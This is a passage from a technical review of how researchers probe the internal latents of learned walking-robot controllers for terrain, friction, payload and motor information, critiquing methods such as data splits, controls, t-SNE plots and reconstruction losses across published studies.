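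The imbalance can be much larger than this. *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) analyses 32,768 latent points, each with 3,072 numbers, from eight quadrupeds. That is plenty of data on walking speed, which changes within every recording, but only eight data points on a property such as leg length. A linear probe can fit eight points perfectly with seven inputs.

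*PRISM* (Lee and Yu, 2026) compares an ordinary policy for the Unitree G1 humanoid with one whose first layer also multiplies learned combinations of its inputs. Ridge probes predict foot slip and joint power over the next five control steps, or 0.05 seconds. Lee and Yu hold out a random 20% of windows, standardise using only the fitting data and leave the intercept unpenalised. For joint power, the squared error on the standardised target is 0.328 for the ordinary policy and 0.282 for the modified one, or an R² of about 0.67 and 0.72.

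The window split probably matters less here than it would for friction, because slip and joint power change from moment to moment. Lee and Yu state that their protocol does not test unseen trajectories or match the two policies in layer or width. They read 256 numbers from an early layer of their own policy and 128 from the last hidden layer of the ordinary one. They also record both policies on states that their own policy generated, so the ordinary policy has to process states it might never have reached. Each of these choices could favour their policy, and together they could explain a gap as small as 0.05. Pan and colleagues avoid the splitting problem by fitting and evaluating in separate environments.

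### Gait phase, speed and terrain

A walking robot's latent usually changes during each stride. *Next Steps* (2021) found that the latent space of a learned model of quadruped gaits was clustered by which feet were on the ground. Its successor, *VAE-Loco* (2022), found that the latent traces oscillations with different phases during a trot. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that hidden states also settle into closed loops in mazes and video games.

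The effect of the latent's oscillation over each stride on a probe's score depends on the target. Friction and payload do not change with the stride, so the oscillation acts as noise and lowers a linear probe's score. Averaging the latent over whole strides removes most of this noise, but the policy never receives that average, so the score without averaging should be reported too. Foot contact, foot height and joint power do change with the stride, so a probe can predict much of their variation from gait phase alone. Its score then overstates how much the latent encodes about the ground. This risk is greatest when the controller receives a clock signal, as Pan and colleagues' does.

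Pooling all phases can also hide real differences. In *Mind the Phase*, Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues (2026) measured how many independent directions of change in the observations affect the actions of policies for the Spot quadruped. Over all states, the counts for two types of network were almost identical, at 9.77 and 9.85. But one type's count was 1.36 higher when at most one foot was on the ground than when at least three were, while the other's differed by only 0.11. Tommaselli and colleagues recommend logging foot contacts for this reason, and a probe's score can also be broken down by the number of feet on the ground.

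Speed commands don't distort a probe's score if the simulator draws them independently of the parameters. But terrain level often depends on the parameters, because many training programs move a robot to harder ground once it walks well. Robots with good grip and light loads are then more likely to be on rough ground, and a probe that detects only roughness will get a positive score for friction. Falls can also create correlations. If robots with heavy loads on slippery floors fall early and drop out of the data, load and friction become correlated among the robots that remain.

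The best remedy is to draw friction, payload, command and terrain independently for the logging runs and to record how many robots fall. Where that is impossible, the analyst can fit one probe to the suspect variables alone and another to those variables plus the latent:

ΔR² = R²(latent and suspect variables) − R²(suspect variables alone)

The difference is the latent's own contribution, though it can be an underestimate. Actual walking speed, for example, depends partly on friction, so subtracting speed's contribution also removes some of the real signal about friction.

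### Controls

Even with a clean split, the decoder's score doesn't show where the information came from. A history encoder receives sensor data that may already reveal the payload, and nearly any transformation of those data will preserve some of that information. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reports that probes decode significant information even from random features. Five comparisons, all using the same robots and split, help to interpret the score.

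A probe trained on the current observation alone shows how well each parameter can be decoded without memory. Payload may be decoded well this way because its weight makes the joints sag.

A probe trained on the encoder's whole input, the raw history, estimates how much information about a parameter that input contains. In RMA, the input is 50 steps of 42 numbers, or 2,100 in all, so a linear probe fitted to 200 robots needs a strong penalty to avoid overfitting. A network trained on many more robots gives a better estimate. Because the latent is computed from the history, the best possible decoder of the history can't do worse than a decoder of the latent. If the latent scores higher in practice, the history probe was too weak.

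**An untrained encoder** has the same architecture as the student's encoder but random weights. If a decoder scores as well on its latents as on the trained encoder's, training did not make the quantity easier to decode. *UniLAP* uses a simpler version for camera images, which randomly projects the image features to the latent's width.

**Shuffled labels.** In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word in a vocabulary a random part of speech and used that label every time the word occurred. A linear probe of a language model scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones. A network with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high accuracy on the real labels was weak evidence about the language model. They call the difference between the two scores *selectivity*. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised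 selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 points while barely reducing accuracy on the real labels. Dropout, a common way to regularize such networks, did not reliably raise it.

For walking robots, the robot takes the place of the word. The analyst has to shuffle the friction values among robots, so that all 1,000 windows of one robot share the same wrong value. Shuffling them window by window leaves no pattern to memorise, so the control will look fine even when the split is faulty. With whole robots held out, the shuffled score should be around zero or below. Repeating the shuffle a hundred times shows how high a score can get by luck. The amount of memorisation also depends on the latent. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels fell substantially when a randomly initialised language model replaced the trained one.

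**Decoding the teacher's latent** shows whether the student's training target contained the quantity. *UniLAP* divides the student's R² by the teacher's and gets 62% and 57% on two datasets and a full match on a third. This ratio can mislead for friction. If the teacher's R² is 0.90 and the student's is 0.15, the student recovers only 17% of the teacher's score, but it may be close to the limit of 0.16 that motion allows over RMA's friction range.

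Together the scores narrow down the explanation:

| Pattern of scores | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels clearly above 0 | Robot identity leaks through the split, so the other scores are unreliable |
| Latent about equal to the current observation | The encoder's memory adds nothing readable about this quantity |
| Latent above the current observation, equal to the untrained encoder | The history contains the quantity, and even a random summary preserves it |
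| Latent well above both | Training made the quantity easier to read |
| Raw history high, latent low | The encoder discarded the quantity or stores it in a form the probe cannot read |
| Raw history low, teacher high | The motion probably does not reveal the quantity, and a better student would not help |
| Raw history high, teacher and student low | The teacher had no use for the quantity, so the student never learned it |

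None of these patterns shows that the policy acts on the information.

### The Rubik's-cube hand

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) is an early example of this kind of analysis. OpenAI trained a recurrent policy entirely in simulation to manipulate a cube with a five-fingered hand, using randomized physics that became more varied as the policy improved. The policy was neither given the physical parameters nor trained to estimate them.

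Akkaya and colleagues probed the policy's memory for the cube's size and mass, gravity, and the length of the simulation's time step. The recurrent network, an LSTM, keeps two memory vectors, and they gave the probe the sum of the two. Joining the vectors end to end would be safer, since information can cancel in a sum. The probe had one hidden layer of 64 units and estimated whether a quantity was above or below its average. They collected memory states after 1, 30, 60 and 120 steps, or 0.08 to 9.6 seconds, and tested the probe on new environments with newly drawn values, which is equivalent to holding out whole robots.

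After one step, accuracy was close to 50%, the level of random guessing. It then rose quickly to over 80% for cube size but stayed at 50–60% for cube mass. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that size matters more than mass for turning the cube's faces. In a related task, where the hand reorients a plain block, the memory held more information about mass. They attribute this to the policy tossing the block.

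The mass result may be no better than chance. According to the paper, the simulator drew masses uniformly between 0.036 and 0.158 kg, and the threshold was 0.0902 kg, so a probe that always predicts "heavier" would be right about 56% of the time. The size result is much stronger, but it may not require memory, because the policy receives fingertip positions, which are further apart on a larger cube. The low accuracy after one step does not rule this out, since the hand may not yet have gripped the cube properly. A probe of the current observation at 4.8 seconds would have settled whether memory was needed.

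An above-or-below score can be converted to a rough R². If the true value and the estimate are jointly normal with correlation r, and the threshold is the mean, they fall on the same side with probability

P = ½ + arcsin(r)/π, so r = sin(π(P − ½))

An accuracy of 80% corresponds to a correlation of 0.81 and an R² of 0.65, while 60% corresponds to an R² of 0.10. The conversion is approximate because Akkaya and colleagues' parameters were uniformly distributed. The table shows the converted values for four block-reorientation policies, with a decoder predicting cube size after 60 steps.

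| Diversity of training environments (nats per parameter) | Training time (days) | Accuracy | Matching R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.881 | 0.64 | 68% | 0.29 |
| −0.135 | 4.37 | 75% | 0.50 |
| 0.126 | 13.76 | 79% | 0.62 |
| 0.305 | not given | 83% | 0.74 |

Akkaya and colleagues interpret this as a link between diverse training and what the memory stores. But training time also increases with diversity, at least in the first three rows, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

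They also tracked the cube-size estimate over time, using a probe that assigned probabilities to eight equal size ranges. The probe's uncertainty started at 3 bits, the value for a uniform guess among eight, and fell by about 0.9 bits in under five seconds. For jointly normal variables, 0.9 bits corresponds to an R² of 0.71, which fits the accuracy figures well. But the drop measures the probe's confidence, and an overconfident probe would show a larger drop without being more accurate. The probe's error on the true labels is a safer measure.

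### What other plots and scores can show

*Mutual information* measures how much knowing the latent reduces uncertainty about a parameter, whatever the shape of the relationship. For a parameter Y and a latent Z, a probe gives a lower bound:

I(Y; Z) ≥ H(Y) − CE

The mutual information I between the latent and the parameter Y is at least H(Y) − CE, where H(Y) is the uncertainty in the parameter before looking at the latent and CE is the probe's cross-entropy on test data, which penalises confident mistakes. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) applies this bound to vision-language models, and in several of them it was zero because the probe did worse than a guess from the overall frequencies. For jointly normal variables, I = −½ log₂(1 − R²) bits.

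Other estimators don't use a probe and instead compare distances between neighbouring points. They can detect curved relationships that ridge regression misses, but they can be misled by repeated windows from the same robot. If a window's nearest neighbours all come from the same robot, they share the same friction, and the estimate will be high even if the latent encodes only payload. Using one averaged latent per robot avoids this but leaves 200 points, which is few for such an estimator.

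A *correlation heatmap* shows the correlation of every latent number with every parameter. It can reveal a single number that tracks friction, but it misses information spread over several. If eight uncorrelated latent numbers each have a correlation of 0.35 with friction, every cell looks weak, yet together they explain 98% of its variance. The heatmap also depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. Rotating RMA's latent and adjusting the policy's first layer to compensate would leave the robot's behaviour unchanged but could change every cell. With 8 latent numbers and 17 parameters there are 136 cells, so about seven will pass a 5% significance test by chance, even when the sample size is correctly set to the number of robots. If it is set to the number of windows instead, nearly all the cells may pass.

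*Disentanglement scores* measure how closely each parameter matches a single latent number of its own. The mutual information gap (MIG) compares the two latent numbers most informative about a parameter, and separated attribute predictability (SAP) does the same with prediction scores. DCI (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness) is based on how a predictor spreads its weight over the latent. If two latent numbers are equally informative about friction, MIG and SAP are zero even though a probe would decode friction easily, so a low score is not evidence that friction is missing. Custom scores also need a stated chance level, such as the 0.20 that Chamachot gives for an alignment ratio with five parameters.

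*t-SNE* arranges high-dimensional points on a page so that close neighbours stay close. Colouring the points by friction, foot contact or robot identity can reveal clusters or a faulty recording. The sizes of clusters and the distances between them have no reliable meaning, and the plot can change with the settings. Repeated windows from the same robot are a problem here too. They may form their own cluster because the robot's payload and motors differ from the others', and since they all have the same friction, they also have the same colour, so the plot appears to be sorted by friction. Conversely, if gait phase dominates the distances, the friction colours may look thoroughly mixed even though a ridge probe can decode friction from the latent.

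## What has been decoded about terrain shape and contact

Researchers have decoded terrain from walking controllers in two ways. Some freeze the policy and then fit a decoder, so anything the decoder recovers was already available in the network. Others train the decoder and the policy together, which pushes terrain information into the latent. Their results are therefore weaker evidence of what a policy encodes when it isn't trained to do so.

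### A decoder fitted to a frozen policy

Lee and colleagues froze the student of their blind ANYmal controller and fitted a network with one hidden layer of 196 units to predict the teacher's privileged values, such as ground heights and foot contacts. For contacts, the decoder outputs a probability. For every other value yᵢ, it outputs a mean mᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ, and training minimises

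L = Σᵢ [(mᵢ − yᵢ)² / (2σᵢ²) + log σᵢ]

A large σᵢ reduces the penalty for a wrong mean but increases the second term. The decoder therefore does best when σᵢ matches the size of its typical error for similar inputs.

Their main example is a robot that walks into a 16.8 cm step. On flat ground the front feet rise by at most 12.9 cm (left) and 13.6 cm (right), so the left front foot hits the step and gets trapped. On the next swing, the policy lifts the foot over the edge. In such cases the left front foot rises by up to 22.5 cm. Nobody programmed this reflex. The decoded terrain changes along with it:

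1. When the foot hits the step, the decoded ground in front of the front legs rises and its σ grows. The decoded surface direction at the foot correctly indicates a frontal collision.
2. While the foot is lifted over the edge, the decoded heights and surface directions adjust to the step.
3. After the robot has stepped up, σ stays high.

Lee and colleagues interpret the last change as anticipation of generally rough terrain, but the training terrain offers a more modest explanation. The simulated terrain consisted of hills, blocks of random height and stairs, and only the blocks and stairs have vertical faces to run into. After a frontal collision, the possible heights of the next patch of ground therefore vary more, and a well-fitted decoder should output a larger σ whether or not the policy prepares for rough terrain.

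The paper also computes the gradient of the commanded foot height with respect to each past sensor reading. At 3.4 seconds into the run, the command was still sensitive to the trapped leg's joint readings from about 2.1 seconds, so the collision still affected the policy's output 1.3 seconds later, within its two-second history. The gradient does not show that this effect passes through the decoded step height.

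When the real ANYmal robot pushed through dense vegetation, the decoder estimated a force opposing its motion, and σ for the ground heights was notably high. The training simulation included external forces but no plants. The direction of the estimated force is plausible, but there was no true value to compare it with.

The step-up is a convincing illustration, but Lee and colleagues give no R² or error for any decoded quantity. Their decoder received both the latent and the current observation, which includes joint positions, recent joint position errors and the phase of each leg. These may be enough to detect a contact. Once the front feet are on a step, the body's pitch and the leg angles also indicate much of the step's height. Fitting a second decoder to the observation alone would have shown how much the latent contributed.

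The student encoded terrain partly because it was trained to match the teacher's latent. The teacher's encoder was trained only for reward, with no requirement to preserve the terrain values, so any terrain information it passed to the student had survived that training. Lee and colleagues also trained a student on actions alone. Fitting the same decoder to that student would have shown how much terrain information it picks up without a latent to imitate.

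### A decoder trained with the policy

Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, gave ANYmal a height map built from lidar or depth cameras. The student receives 208 height samples around its feet, along with its proprioception. A recurrent network combines them into a latent that the paper calls the *belief state*. With b′ₜ for the recurrent network's output and ℓₜ for features of the height samples, the belief state is

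bₜ = g(b′ₜ) + αₜ ⊙ ℓₜ

where g is a small network and αₜ is a set of learned weights between 0 and 1, also computed from b′ₜ. When the map is unreliable, the weights can shut it out.

A decoder reconstructs the true heights and 50 privileged values from the belief state, and its error is part of the student's training loss:

L = L_imitation + 0.5 · L_reconstruction

The student's training loss has two terms. The first is the squared difference between the student's and the teacher's actions. The second, weighted by 0.5, trains both the encoder and the decoder, so it makes the belief state easier to decode even if the policy does not need the extra information. Successful decoding therefore shows mainly that training with the second term worked. To find out what the student would have encoded for control alone, one would have to set that weight to zero, retrain the student and then fit a decoder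 to the frozen encoder's output.

When the map is good, an accurate reconstruction also reveals little about inference from touch, since the height features can pass almost directly into bₜ. The informative cases are those where the map is wrong. Miki and colleagues staged several on the real robot:

| Obstacle | Height map | Decoded terrain |
|---|---|---|
| Soft foam block | Shows a solid block | Starts high, drops quickly when the foot sinks in |
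| Clear acrylic block | Mostly misses the block | Starts flat, rises after the foot hits it |
| Two stairs, sensors covered | Random noise | Changes after the foot hits the first riser |

After the robot stepped on the foam, the decoded height stayed low even after the foot had left the ground. The map still showed a solid block, so the correction had to come from memory. This is good evidence that the recurrent network can store information from foot contact and use it to override camera or lidar data.

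Miki and colleagues had trained the network on such conflicts. In 30% of episodes, they shifted the heights by large offsets to imitate soft ground or a drifting map. In another 10%, they added so much noise that the map was useless. Training therefore penalised the student whenever it reproduced a false map. A controller trained only on accurate maps might never have learned to correct a false one by touch.

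### SleepWalking: reconstruction used only in training

Pan and colleagues' method for blind walking, SWAQ, has no teacher. A recurrent network (an LSTM) and one further layer, the shared trunk, compress the history into 256 numbers. The policy head takes these numbers as input and outputs the action, using hidden layers of 256 and 128 units. A decoder used only in training takes the same numbers and predicts the body's velocity, the noise-free observation and a grid of ground heights, all for the next control step, 20 ms later. For the humanoid, the observation has 50 numbers and the height grid has 54.

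The reconstruction error trains the LSTM, the trunk and the decoder, while the policy head learns from reward alone. The policy never receives the decoder's output, and Pan and colleagues remove the decoder when they run the controller on the robot. In DreamWaQ, by contrast, the policy receives the estimator's output directly.

Ridge probes on the trunk and on both hidden layers of the policy head test how far the information travels. Terrain in the trunk would be no surprise, because training put it there. The more interesting scores come from the 128-unit layer just before the action. Pan and colleagues probe that layer for two versions of each quantity: the simulator's true value and the value that SWAQ's own decoder reconstructs. These are the humanoid's scores:

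| Quantity | R² for the true value | R² for the network's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Height scan | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Height features | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Forward grade | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| Body velocity | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Joint velocity | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Previous action | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The 0.92 score measures how much of the blind humanoid's internal estimate of the ground remains linearly readable in the last hidden layer, while the figure for the accuracy of its estimate of the real ground is 0.54. The reconstruction is computed entirely from the trunk's 256 numbers, so a probe that predicts it well has recovered another function of those numbers, and the real ground does not enter the score. A probe could match the decoder perfectly even if the decoder output a steep slope on every flat floor and a flat floor on every slope.

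The two scores together also give a rough accuracy for the decoder itself. If training brings the reconstruction to the posterior mean, its remaining error is uncorrelated with anything in the policy head, and a probe can predict the true terrain only as far as it can predict the reconstruction:

R²(probe, true) = R²(probe, reconstruction) × R²(reconstruction, true)

The last factor is about 0.59 (0.54 / 0.92) for the height scan and about 0.71 for forward grade. So roughly 41% of the variance in the height scan is missing because the history representation does not determine it, and only another 5% becomes unreadable between that representation and the last hidden layer. These are estimates, because a real decoder falls somewhat short of the ideal. They suggest that the gap between 0.92 and 0.54 comes mostly from missing terrain information, and little from the policy head discarding what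 the trunk contains.

Even the R² of 0.66 for forward grade does not show that the latent encodes how steep the stairs are. A third of the training terrain is ascending stairs and a third is descending stairs, with steps of up to 25 cm and treads of 28 to 35 cm. If the probe data have the same mix and the step heights are evenly spread, a latent that distinguished only "upstairs", "downstairs" and "other" would reach an R² of about 0.7. Scoring the probe separately on ascending stairs would show whether the latent also encodes their steepness.

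Probing the current observation would show how much of this score depends on memory, and probing a policy head with random weights would show how much depends on training.

#### The first contact with a stair

The average scores don't show how the estimate develops. Pan and colleagues follow the simulated humanoid as its left foot first hits a riser. The true forward grade is about 0.3 radians.

| Time after contact | What happens | Reconstructed terrain |
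|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Left foot hits the riser with a horizontal force of 0.79 kN | Grade jumps to 0.175 rad, but the height map is still nearly flat |
| From 0.3 s | Right foot makes repeated, weaker contacts | Grade keeps rising |
| 0.42 s | Contacts continue | Grade exceeds 0.5 rad |
| 0.52 s | The robot is still working its way up | Height map has a clear upward shape |
| 1.0 s | Left foot gains support on the first tread | Grade moves back towards 0.3 rad and the map error falls |

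With 30 cm treads, grades of 0.175, 0.3 and 0.5 radians correspond to steps about 5, 9 and 16 cm high. The estimate rises from roughly half the true step height to well above it before settling. The policy does not receive contact forces, so the estimate comes entirely from the motion of the joints and body.

The overshoot may come from the training distribution. The reward encourages the robot to lift its feet at least 10 cm above the terrain, so in training a foot will mostly hit risers higher than that. The midpoint between 10 cm and the 25 cm maximum is 17.5 cm, which gives a grade of about 0.5 radians on an average tread. An ideal estimator whose only information was that a foot had struck a stair would output a value close to this, and further contacts would then correct it. Pan and colleagues do not test this explanation, and a single approach to a staircase cannot confirm it. Repeating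 the analysis on stairs of 5, 10, 15 and 20 cm could confirm it if the early estimates were similar for all heights and separated only later.

As a second check, they feed the reconstructed observations back into the policy for one second (50 control steps) without real sensor data. When this starts during steady climbing, the imagined robot keeps stepping upwards with alternating legs. When it starts just after the first collision, the imagined robot ends in a badly unbalanced pose. Errors accumulate when a one-step decoder runs on its own output, so this pose doesn't imply that the real robot would fall. But the difference between the two runs is consistent with the timeline, in which the reconstruction is poor at the collision and improves as a climbing pattern forms.

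#### Why the stairs come out as ramps

In the reconstructed height maps, the sharp edges of stairs become smooth, almost flat slopes. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the squared-error loss, which is minimized by predicting the posterior mean. Suppose the history implies that there is a 12 cm riser somewhere in the next 30 cm, with every position equally likely. The average height then rises evenly from 0 to 12 cm over that distance, so the reconstruction with the lowest expected squared error is a ramp, even though none of the possible terrains contains one.

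The ramp has the correct average slope, which explains why forward grade is the easiest single terrain value to decode, but it does not show where the edge is. It is probably good enough for deciding to lift the feet higher, but a planner that needs exact footholds should not use it. Robots with sensors have a related problem. Miki and colleagues report that their policy treats the ground as continuous where an edge hides what lies beyond it, so the robot may step off and fall.

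The clearest example of lost edge information is the Go1 quadruped, where the probe for the true *signed step edge* has a negative R² in the layer before the action. A probe can score below zero simply because it fitted chance patterns in the training environments, so the negative R² does not mean that the latent contains false information about the edge. A small neural network might still find the edge.

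Otherwise the Go1 results resemble the humanoid's, but the score for the reconstructed height scan is lower (0.72 against 0.92) and the score for the true direction of gravity relative to the body is higher (0.85 against 0.69). Pan and colleagues suggest that the Go1's policy represents terrain more through body attitude and the humanoid's more through local ground shape. That is possible, but the higher gravity score could also arise because gravity direction varies more on the Go1, since a quadruped's trunk usually tilts with the stairs while a humanoid keeps its torso upright. With more variation, the same absolute error gives a higher R². Gravity errors in degrees would allow a fairer comparison.

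Both robots climbed and descended real stairs, with 10 cm steps for the humanoid and 13 cm steps for the Go1, but the probe scores come from simulation. Like Miki and colleagues, Pan and colleagues trained the latent to contain terrain, so their scores do not show how much terrain information it would contain if trained on reward alone. For comparison, they trained a policy with the same recurrent architecture but no reconstruction loss, which earned less reward and reached easier terrain than the full version. They do not compare the two policies' probe scores, which would have been the most direct measure in their study of whether a policy encodes terrain without being trained to.

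### Terrain clusters, or gait clusters?

Other researchers have looked for terrain information in policies that were not trained to reconstruct terrain. In *Learning Humanoid Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Radosavovic, Kamat and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to control Digit, a humanoid robot. The transformer receives the last 16 time steps of proprioception and actions, about a third of a second. They first trained it to continue recorded walks on flat ground, then improved it with reinforcement learning on slopes, hills, obstacles and rough ground. A t-SNE plot of its last hidden layer shows a clear cluster for each of six terrains.

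No loss term encouraged these clusters to form. But they may reflect how the robot walks rather than an estimate of the ground, since several findings suggest that differences in gait would be enough to produce them.

The first comes from the same robot, for which Radosavovic and colleagues plot the hip and knee angles over a stride and find different curves for flat, uphill and downhill walking. The policy receives joint angles, body velocity and the direction of gravity as inputs, and its last hidden layer is also used to compute the next action. If the robot moves differently on a slope, the activity in that layer has to differ too, and t-SNE will tend to separate the points for sloped ground from those for flat ground.

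In their comparison of a hard trail with loose sand, the hip follows the same path on both surfaces, but the motors apply more torque on sand. Under PD control, more torque at the same angle and speed requires a more distant target or different gains, and this policy outputs both. Its actions therefore differ between the surfaces even though the gait looks the same, and a cluster for sand could simply be a cluster of stronger commands.

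Results from a quadruped are consistent with this. *SLR* (Chen, Wan and colleagues, 2024) trained a blind policy whose 20-number latent is learned without privileged information, and recorded that latent as a simulated robot crossed an upward slope, descending stairs, flat ground and ascending stairs in turn. In a t-SNE plot of the latent, each terrain produces a ring, with a "tail" where the robot moves on to the next terrain. A repeating stride would produce such a ring. The robot climbs on both the slope and the ascending stairs, and their rings are similar even though the slope is smooth and the stairs have edges.

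Chen, Wan and colleagues also plot the latent of a policy whose encoder receives ten privileged values, including foot height, foot contact and friction. The points are scattered and only weakly related to terrain. They take this as a weakness of privileged information. But this encoder had direct access to foot heights, while the one that produced the tidy rings had access only to motion. This is what one would expect if the rings trace the motion, so tidy clusters are a doubtful measure of terrain knowledge.

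Clusters can also appear for reasons unrelated to the ground. In *Learning Agility and Adaptive Legged Locomotion via Curricular Hindsight Reinforcement Learning* (2023), activations in the last hidden layer of a quadruped's student network cluster by velocity command, which the network receives as an input and does not have to infer. If each terrain comes from one continuous recording, as in the *SLR* plot, any other difference between recordings can also help separate the terrains.

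So gait differences alone could produce the published clusters. A better test would extend the ΔR² comparison to terrain type by comparing a classifier that receives the current observation and action with one that also receives the latent.

As with walking speed and friction, subtracting the gait also removes part of the real terrain signal. The most useful moments therefore come after the robot has touched an obstacle but before the relevant leg has responded. This happens with a quadruped's hind legs at every step. For a short time after a front foot strikes the edge, the hind legs may still be moving as they would on flat ground. An analyst can pair these moments with moments of flat-ground walking that have nearly the same current observation, then test whether the latent predicts the height of the step the hind legs are about to reach.

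## What has been decoded about friction, payload and motors

The ground under a robot changes at every step, but its payload and motor strength usually stay the same for a whole walk. Evidence that latents contain these fixed quantities is more limited than the evidence for terrain. The best-known example is a plot of one robot crossing an oily sheet.

### The oil sheet and the sandbag

Kumar and colleagues had the A1 robot walk across an oiled plastic sheet with its feet wrapped in plastic, and it succeeded in 90% of runs. For one run, they plot the knee torque, the foot contacts, and the first and fifth of the eight latent extrinsics, smoothed with a median filter. Both extrinsics shift when the robot starts slipping at about 2 seconds. The gait then roughly recovers its old rhythm, with slightly higher torque, but the two extrinsics stay shifted. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the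 latent still captures the slippery surface.

The history encoder receives only the last half-second of motion, so a memory of the first slip can't explain why the two latent values stay shifted. Something in the robot's recent motion must be keeping them there. Further small slips would do this, and they carry real information about friction. The adjusted gait could also do it, because the latent changes the commands, which change the motion that goes back into the encoder. The shift might therefore sustain itself for a while even on dry ground. Letting the robot walk off the oil onto dry plastic would show how quickly the values return.

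The choice of two numbers out of eight also weakens the evidence. If each number had a 20% chance of making a similar shift at that moment for an unrelated reason, independently of the others, at least two of the eight would shift about half the time. Plotting all eight over several runs, with and without oil, would show whether the oil caused the shifts.

The single run supports the conclusion that part of the latent responded on real hardware at about the time of the slip. Nobody fitted a probe to convert the two numbers into a friction coefficient. A slip also disturbs the joints, the body's tilt and the foot contacts at once, so a latent that responded only to disturbances could produce much the same plot.

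In the supplement, Kumar and colleagues throw a 5 kg payload onto the robot's back mid-run. The body dips and recovers, the torque settles at a higher level, and the second and seventh extrinsics jump and stay shifted. The lasting shift is easier to explain here because the payload loads the joints all the time. The oil plot omits the second and seventh extrinsics and the payload plot omits the first and fifth, so all four may respond to both friction and load, rather than one pair encoding each.

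*Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control* (2024) compares a two-legged robot's latent over the same stretch of a run under default settings and with one setting changed at a time: link masses, their centres of mass, motor gains, friction, joint damping, communication delay or sensor noise. The latent changes with these settings, and because only one differs at a time, coincidence is a much less likely explanation than in the oil plot. But this doesn't show that each parameter can be decoded. If heavier links and softer motor gains move the latent in the same direction, a probe can't determine which of them changed. Testing for this requires varying all the parameters at once and fitting a decoder.

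### What a biped's memory contained

In *Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion*, Siekmann, Valluri and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent policies for Cassie, a two-legged robot, with and without randomization of 61 physical parameters. They then fitted a separate decoder to the memory of each policy, using 40,000 data points, and tested it on 10,000.

Randomized training clearly improved the decoding of one parameter, the fore-aft position of the pelvis's centre of mass. The decoder's average error was 30.8% for a policy trained with randomization and 62.4% for one trained without it. For most other parameters, randomization gave no advantage, and the decoder could estimate them roughly from either policy's memory. So a policy that had never experienced varying joint masses during training stored about as much information about them as one that had. Any summary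 of recent motion would probably contain that information, including one from an untrained encoder.

Siekmann and colleagues suggest that joint mass and damping mattered too little for the policy to track, so it learned a single gait that worked for all their values. The centre of mass varied over 31 cm, which was too much for one gait. If this explanation is right, widening a parameter's range could raise its probe score by making it more useful for the policy to encode.

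The size of the errors is less certain than their ranking. Siekmann and colleagues also report the errors as 1.77 and 2.99 mm, less than 1% of the 31 cm range, which would make both decoders nearly perfect. That is hard to reconcile with errors of 30% and 62%. The percentages would make more sense if the unit were centimetres.

### DynaMITE: one block per parameter

If a policy has no reason of its own to encode a parameter, a developer can train it to do so. Chamachot tried this with DynaMITE, a controller for a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. Its latent has 24 numbers in five blocks: four for friction, six for mass, six for motor strength, four for contact stiffness and four for action delay. A small transformer computes them from the last eight observations and actions, or 160 ms. During training, a small network g on each block z_f predicts that block's true parameter θ_f, and the errors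 enter the loss:

L = L_PPO + c·L_value + 0.1 · Σ_f ‖g_f(z_f) − θ_f‖²

The first two terms are the usual reinforcement-learning losses. The policy receives the latent and the current observation, and the five prediction networks are used only during training. Chamachot then fitted ridge probes and one-hidden-layer probes to this latent and, for comparison, to the 128-number memory of an LSTM policy trained on reward alone.

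| Parameter | DynaMITE, ridge R² | DynaMITE, network R² | LSTM, ridge R² | LSTM, network R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | 0.000 | −0.001 | 0.026 | 0.101 |
| Mass | 0.000 | −0.002 | 0.012 | 0.018 |
| Motor strength | 0.000 | −0.002 | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| Contact stiffness | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.006 | 0.045 |
| Action delay | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

The probes recovered nothing from the latent that Chamachot had trained to contain these parameters, and very little from the LSTM.

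Chamachot also clamped each of the five blocks in turn while the robot walked. The policy scores about −4.5. Clamping changed its reward by an average of 0.007 to 0.021, depending on the block, and never by as much as 0.05, so the policy hardly depended on any single block. This test can't show whether the policy would use friction information, because the probes found none in the block to remove.

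To separate the effect of the labels from that of squeezing the history into 24 numbers, Chamachot trained ten controllers for each of four combinations. These are the average rewards, where less negative is better:

| | No parameter labels | Parameter labels |
|---|---|---|
| Policy receives the 24-number latent | −4.51 | −4.46 |
| Policy receives the full 128 features | −4.64 | −4.64 |

Averaged over both rows, the labels improve the reward by 0.03 (p = 0.73), and the narrow latent improves it by 0.16 (p = 0.21). Neither effect is statistically significant, though Chamachot credits the narrow latent with the gain. The p-value for the labels implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.03 ± 0.2, which includes the 0.16 measured for the narrow latent.

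The remaining argument for DynaMITE is its robustness. Chamachot varied friction, pushes and action delay together in a sweep over five levels of severity. In the table, "severe" is the average of the two hardest levels. Chamachot calculates the loss in reward relative to ordinary randomized conditions, but the last column gives it relative to the sweep's starting level, which has normal friction and no pushes or delay.

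| Policy | Randomized conditions | Starting level | Severe | Loss from randomized | Loss from starting level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynaMITE | −4.48 | −4.38 | −4.58 | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| LSTM | −4.18 | −3.56 | −4.88 | 16.7% | 37% |
| Plain transformer | −4.77 | −4.67 | −4.81 | 0.8% | 3.0% |
| No history | −5.32 | −5.68 | −5.66 | 6.4% | about 0% |

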